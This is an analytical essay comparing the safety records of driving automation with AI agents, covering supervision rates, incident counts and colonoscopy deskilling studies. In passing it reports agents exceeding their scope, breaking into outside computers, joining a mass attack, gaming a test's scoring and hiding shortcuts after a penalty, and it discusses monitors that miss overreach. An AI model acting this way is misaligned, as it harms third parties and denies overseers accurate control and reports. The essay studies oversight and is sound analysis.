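Of these agents, those that write software have been studied most closely in everyday use. By default, a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can let it proceed without asking.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.

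Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This explanation is plausible, and the change may be a good use of attention, but it also means that users see some mistakes only after the agent has made them. That delay matters much more when the agent deletes a backup than when it writes a bad function, which the user can change back.

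The interruption figures don't show how many mistakes users miss. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, they trusted the agent more, or both. As with Autopilot, the risk depends on how often the system fails and how often the person misses a failure, and the study measures neither directly.

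The agents are also working for longer between messages. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Stopping to ask is a useful safeguard when the agent is unsure, but it would not have helped much with Mythos 5, whose reasoning repeatedly justified continuing.

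Requiring an agent to ask permission for everything doesn't guarantee careful supervision. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users had stopped reading the requests, since a careful user would also approve most of them if most were harmless. But someone who has approved the last 50 requests is likely to give the next one less thought.

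Anthropic responded with an "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem dangerous. In Anthropic's own tests, the second model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Auto mode is better than no check at all and could be better than a bored user's review, but it could be worse than the review of a careful user who reads every request.

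With users' consent, a company could plant harmless errors in an agent's work and count how many the users catch, to find out how many mistakes people miss. Comparing beginners with experienced users, and weaker agents with stronger ones, would show whether users pay less attention as the agent improves.

### No count of incidents per task

No company publishes how often its agents cause harm per task in ordinary use. METR has come closest to a systematic record. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' participation. In a June progress report, METR (2026) rated individual incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it was. These ratings help show how serious the known incidents are, but not how common such incidents are.

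The figures that do exist give wildly different answers depending on what they count.

| Incidents | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its scope and affected real people or organisations | 43 runs of AISI's hacking test | 1 in 5 |
| 3 break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July | 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 break-ins that Anthropic had found by September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

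The first rate comes from a test in which a model with its safeguards off was asked to hack. The second includes many runs in which the model may never have had a working connection. The third is lower still because Anthropic searched as widely as it could, including training runs and logs in which a break-in was hardly possible. None of these rates applies to an ordinary user's agent, which has more safeguards but may hold that user's passwords.

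Nobody can calculate an offset share for agents without a rate for ordinary use. The calculation would require the number of tasks at each level of access, the harm agents caused, and the harm people or weaker software would have caused doing the same work. It would also require a record of the dangerous actions that users and filters stopped, since those show what would happen if supervision weakened. Companies already log much of this activity, and Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that at least one of them could count the incidents.

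## What the cases share and what carries over to general-purpose AI

Researchers have measured how several kinds of driving automation affect crashes, but comparable measurements are lacking for AI agents. The more capable driving systems haven't consistently reduced crashes more. Stability control reduced fatal crashes even though it can't detect the road ahead, while researchers have found no clear benefit from lane centring, which can.

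| Case | Who is in control | Harm targeted | Measured change | New harm found | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | Driver | Skids during braking | All car crashes −6%, fatal crashes about 0 | More fatal run-off-road crashes | Strong |
| Stability control | Driver | Skids of all kinds | Fatal crashes −14% (cars), −28% (light trucks) | None | Fairly strong |
| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | Driver, except in an emergency | Running into the vehicle ahead | −49% | False braking, costlier repairs | Strong |
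| Partial automation (Nissan, BMW) | System, with the driver supervising | Rear-end crashes and lane departures | No clear change beyond the emergency features | None, but the studies barely looked | Weak, because of few crashes |
| Tesla Autopilot | System, with the driver supervising | The same | No valid rate | Crashes in plain view of inattentive drivers, accidental switch-offs | Strong on how it fails, weak on how often |
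| Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) | System, with the driver supervising | Driver error in general | Major collisions −49% against newer Teslas driven by hand | Running red lights, late warnings in glare and fog | Weak, because drivers choose when to use it |
| Waymo | System alone | Driver error in general | Crashes −68% | Blocked roads, passing stopped school buses | Strong for crashes, weak for deaths |
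| Cruise and Tesla robotaxis | System, sometimes with a monitor | Driver error in general | No valid rate | A dragged pedestrian, crashes under remote control | Weak on rates |
| AI agents | Agent, with varying human checks | Mistakes by people or weaker software | No rate | Break-ins to outside computers | Weak on rates |

### Four explanations and the cases they fit worst

Several explanations could account for this pattern. Because there are so few cases, each explanation fits most of the cases in the table, so the one it fits worst is the most informative.

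Acting only in emergencies limits the damage a feature can do, but it doesn't determine how much harm the feature prevents. Stability control and AEB may do well because they act only in emergencies and so have little time to make mistakes of their own. But antilock brakes act only during hard braking, and they barely changed the number of fatal crashes. Waymo is the strongest counterexample, since its software drives all the time and has the largest measured reduction in crashes of all kinds.

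A better explanation is that automation reduces harm when it has no human supervisor or leaves the driver's task unchanged. Waymo fits the first condition, and stability control and automatic emergency braking (AEB) fit the second. Partial automation fits neither, because it turns the driver into a monitor, and it has shown no clear benefit. Tesla's FSD is harder to explain. Its drivers must supervise it, yet it had about half as many major collisions as newer Teslas that people drove themselves. Some or all of that difference may come from who used FSD and when. But if FSD itself accounts for much of it, a supervised system can reduce harm, at least once it fails rarely enough to make up for poor supervision.

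Antilock brakes also seem to contradict this explanation, since the driver still brakes and steers. But the right way to do both in an emergency changed. We could reasonably refine the explanation to say that the task has to stay the same in practice, but that would be adjusting it to fit a result we already know, so antilock brakes can't count as further evidence for it.

Outsiders' ability to count failures might matter because regulators, insurers and courts can then press companies to fix them. Antilock brakes fit this explanation worst, because researchers had counted the extra run-off-road crashes by 1994 and later systems still had much the same problem. The counts revealed a problem but not its cause, and the remedy came from a different invention, stability control. Whether outsiders can count failures mostly explains how much we know about a system's effect. Autopilot has no valid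 rate in the table because outsiders lack the data, and its true effect could be good or bad.

The last explanation is that a feature reduces harm if its use doesn't spread to harder conditions. Emergency features are always on, so their use can't spread, and Waymo decides where its cars go. FSD is again the exception, because people used it more on ordinary streets in 2025 and its crash rate still fell. Spreading use brings new failures. For example, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction sites soon after the company expanded onto freeways. The overall crash rate can still fall if the software improves faster than the conditions get harder.

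Of the four explanations, the one about supervision fits best. But the emergency features also leave the driver's task unchanged, so only Waymo's record distinguishes that explanation from the one about emergencies. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a single company, which also limits where its cars drive.

### Why national death rates can't settle the question

Road deaths have fallen, as they should if these features work. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. Only 2014 had a lower rate, at 1.08, according to The Mining Journal's *Early estimate of motor vehicle traffic out* (2026). In the first half of 2026, the rate was 1.02, compared with 1.05 a year earlier (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic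 Fatalities*). Half-year rates aren't comparable with full-year rates, because the rate tends to be higher in the second half.

NHTSA estimates that pedestrian deaths fell by 8% in 2025, from 7,080 to 6,529. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state safety offices, projects 6,732 deaths in *US pedestrian deaths fall third straight year*, which is still 5% more than in 2019.

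However, the timing doesn't match the spread of safety features. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), from a transport research group, gives a rate of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles in 2019, 1.34 in 2020 and 1.38 in 2021. The rate rose 21% in the first year of the pandemic, though cars' safety equipment had not got worse. Much of the fall after 2021 is a return to the pre-pandemic level.

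AEB has spread slowly by comparison. HLDI estimated in 2022 that it was on 18% of registered vehicles in 2021 and would be on 43% in 2026. If 7% of road deaths happen in rear-end crashes of the kind AEB addresses, and AEB prevents 42% of those deaths, the same share as for serious crashes, then fitting it to another 25% of vehicles would cut total deaths by about 0.7% (0.25 × 0.42 × 0.07). Pedestrians and cyclists make up 21% of deaths. If pedestrian detection prevents 10% of those and spreads equally fast, it would cut total deaths by another 0.5%. The combined reduction would be a little over 1% in five years, too small to detect among swings of up to 21% in a single year.

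Driverless cars affect the national figures even less. All of Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 equal less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in one year.

Deaths by vehicle age also suggest that other causes dominate. In 2025, deaths of people inside vehicles less than ten years old fell by 12%, but even inside older vehicles, most of which lack AEB, deaths fell by 9%. Safety features could account for some of the gap, as could a change in how many miles people drove in each group, which the death counts don't adjust for.

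The totals can also give the false impression that cars became safer for the people inside them at the expense of those outside. TRIP reports that deaths of pedestrians and cyclists rose by 8% between 2020 and 2025, while deaths of everyone else fell by 9%. But GHSA points to heavier vehicles with tall, blunt fronts, which it associates with a 43.6% higher risk of death for pedestrians than low, sloped ones (quoted in Streetsblog's *Pedestrian fatalities drop again but more needs to be done* (2026)). NHTSA also began counting riders of motorised bicycles as cyclists in 2022, which inflates the rise. The studies of individual cars are better evidence, and in those, cars with pedestrian detection hit slightly fewer people.

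### From safer cars to safer AI

The argument that the driving record supports optimism about general-purpose AI needs four premises:

1. More capable automation made driving less harmful.
2. Its capability was the reason.
3. AI's failures are enough like crashes for the same thing to happen.
4. People won't use up the gain by supervising AI less or giving it riskier work.

#### Capability and harm on the road

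Comparing versions of the same feature is a fairer test of whether capability reduces harm than comparing antilock brakes with robotaxis, which do different jobs. Automatic emergency braking seems to have become more effective between older and newer models, and the crash rate of Tesla's Full Self-Driving fell between 2024 and 2025, but lane-keeping features didn't measurably improve. The record therefore gives moderate support to the narrow claim that a better version of a system tends to do less harm in the same job, but general-purpose AI is seldom used for the same job from one version to the next.

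It is also hard to separate the effects of capability and restraint. Waymo kept its passenger service off freeways for years and expanded city by city, and these limits may explain part of its low crash rate. They can't explain all of it, because the human drivers in the comparison were also driving off freeways in the same urban areas. Most likely, capable software made the low crash rate possible, and the limits kept the cars where the software could achieve it. Cruise also had permission to operate without drivers, but its software couldn't detect that a person was under the car.

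AI developers face a similar problem of attribution, since newer models usually get more alignment training as well as more capability.

#### Failures that copies share

Most crashes are independent of one another. A driver's mistake in Ohio doesn't make a crash in Texas more likely, so researchers can estimate the crash rate by counting crashes. AI failures may not be independent, because every copy of a model has the same flaws.

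Suppose a company runs a million copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, there will be about 365 a year, and the count for a single year will usually be within 10% of that. If instead all the copies fail together on one day in a million, the average number of failures is the same, but the chance of seeing any in the first year is only about 0.04%, so a year without incidents would be almost no evidence of safety.

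Real systems fall between these extremes, and a single failure can also affect many cars at once. The Waymos that stalled across San Francisco during a power cut, for example, all depended on the same remote staff. But each car could block only the street it was on, whereas copies of an agent can also act together. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which should not be counted as 700 separate incidents.

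#### Attackers and deliberate harm

A crash rate is an average over situations that mostly arise by accident, but an attacker looks for the situation a system handles worst and recreates it repeatedly. A model that fails on one input in a billion may be very safe for ordinary users, but not if an attacker can find that input and send it to every copy of the model. Driving software also has exploitable weaknesses, but none of the crash studies had to account for attackers.

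AI can also do harm deliberately, in the limited sense that a model identifies a step as harmful and takes it anyway to finish a task. A more capable model may do this less often, but when it does, its plan is more likely to succeed. The driving record is almost no guide to this kind of harm, because nearly all the failures in it are mistakes.

The work of Hägele and colleagues suggests that mistakes may still cause much of AI's harm, and the comparison with driving is more useful for mistakes.

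#### No mileage and no fixed area

Miles are a rough measure of exposure, but one mile in Phoenix is reasonably comparable with another. An AI agent's tasks vary far more. An agent may correct a spelling mistake and then change a company's payroll, and counting these as two tasks doesn't show how much riskier the second is.

For bookkeeping or routine programming, researchers should be able to count tasks by level of access and compare agents with people doing the same work. But there is no human benchmark for things people hardly ever do, such as hundreds of workers breaking into another company to learn how their test is scored.

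The owner of a driverless car can also limit where it drives. Waymo, for example, can keep its cars out of a city with heavy snow. An agent with a web browser and a command line has no such boundary unless someone builds one, and in 2026 several of the boundaries companies had built turned out to have gaps.

#### One fix for every copy

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct a mistake in every copy, while a driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Tesla's Autopilot recall reached nearly all the cars it covered, and a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can update it much faster.

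Suppose a flaw causes ten harmful failures a week across all copies of a system. If the company notices and fixes it within four weeks, it causes 40 failures. If nobody could fix it, as with many human weaknesses, it would cause about 5,200 in ten years. Over a long period, fast correction could easily outweigh the disadvantage of shared flaws.

Fixing failures through updates works best when the failures are frequent, visible and individually small. It does little good if the first failure is a disaster, or if nobody notices the flaw. A fix can hide a problem, as when Google's accidental penalty led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. An update may also introduce new flaws and spread them to every copy as quickly as it spreads fixes. Developers can't update copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

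### A test of supervision in medicine

The strongest case for applying the driving record to AI concerns human behaviour, because people supervise both driving automation and AI agents. Someone using an AI agent, like a driver using lane centring, may pay less attention as the system makes fewer mistakes. If this is a general human tendency, it should also appear in other skilled work.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

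In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the centres used it only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

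Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and focused without it.

#### Reasons for doubt

The study randomised which days used AI, but not which patients came before and after AI was introduced. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection, and that three months is a very short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Science Media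 Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also quotes Allan Tucker of Brunel University, who calls the work solid but notes that it tested only one AI system.

The results with AI switched on are another reason for caution. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone before it was introduced, although an analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall without any loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may also have weakened the doctors in the trials' control groups, making AI look more helpful than it was.

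Detection also fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 among the 14 male doctors, so about a quarter of the doctors accounted for roughly two-thirds of the decline. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

In a published letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the effect "skill reallocation". Because AI spots growths reliably, doctors may practise that skill less and pay more attention to examining the whole lining of the bowel. This shift would be harmful mainly when the AI is absent or wrong. The study can't test this idea, because it didn't measure how thoroughly doctors examined the bowel. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

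#### Later studies found no lasting decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The Norwegian study counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

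| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse after giving up AI, but the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

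A Japanese study is closer to the Polish situation because the hospital installed AI in only half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 examinations over three years and found no decline in adenoma detection in the examinations without AI. Doctors may have kept improving with practice over that time, which could have masked a loss of skill.

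Together, these studies make a large, lasting loss of skill look unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller or temporary one. They also test something slightly different from supervision. The main result from Poland concerns doctors working without AI, whereas a driver using Autopilot has to notice the system's mistakes while it is on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment closer to supervision, in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping.

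Relocated harm also appears in medicine. In colonoscopy, AI leads doctors to remove about 11% to 39% more growths that would not have become cancer, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Each removal carries some risk, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths.

### Extra work and replaced work

People give both cars and AI agents more to do as they improve, but the effect on total harm differs. A person would probably have driven most of the miles that FSD or Waymo drives, so a lower crash rate should mean fewer crashes. Agents often do work that nobody would have done without them, such as checking thousands of documents overnight. Their failures on that work add to total harm even if a person doing it would have made more mistakes, though the work may well be worth it.

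The calculation for Waymo's extra traffic applies here too. An agent that causes half as much harm per task as a person would reduces total harm only if more than half of its tasks replace human work. If it causes a tenth as much, the threshold falls to 10%. More capable agents make fewer errors, which lowers the threshold, but they are also useful for more work that no person was doing.
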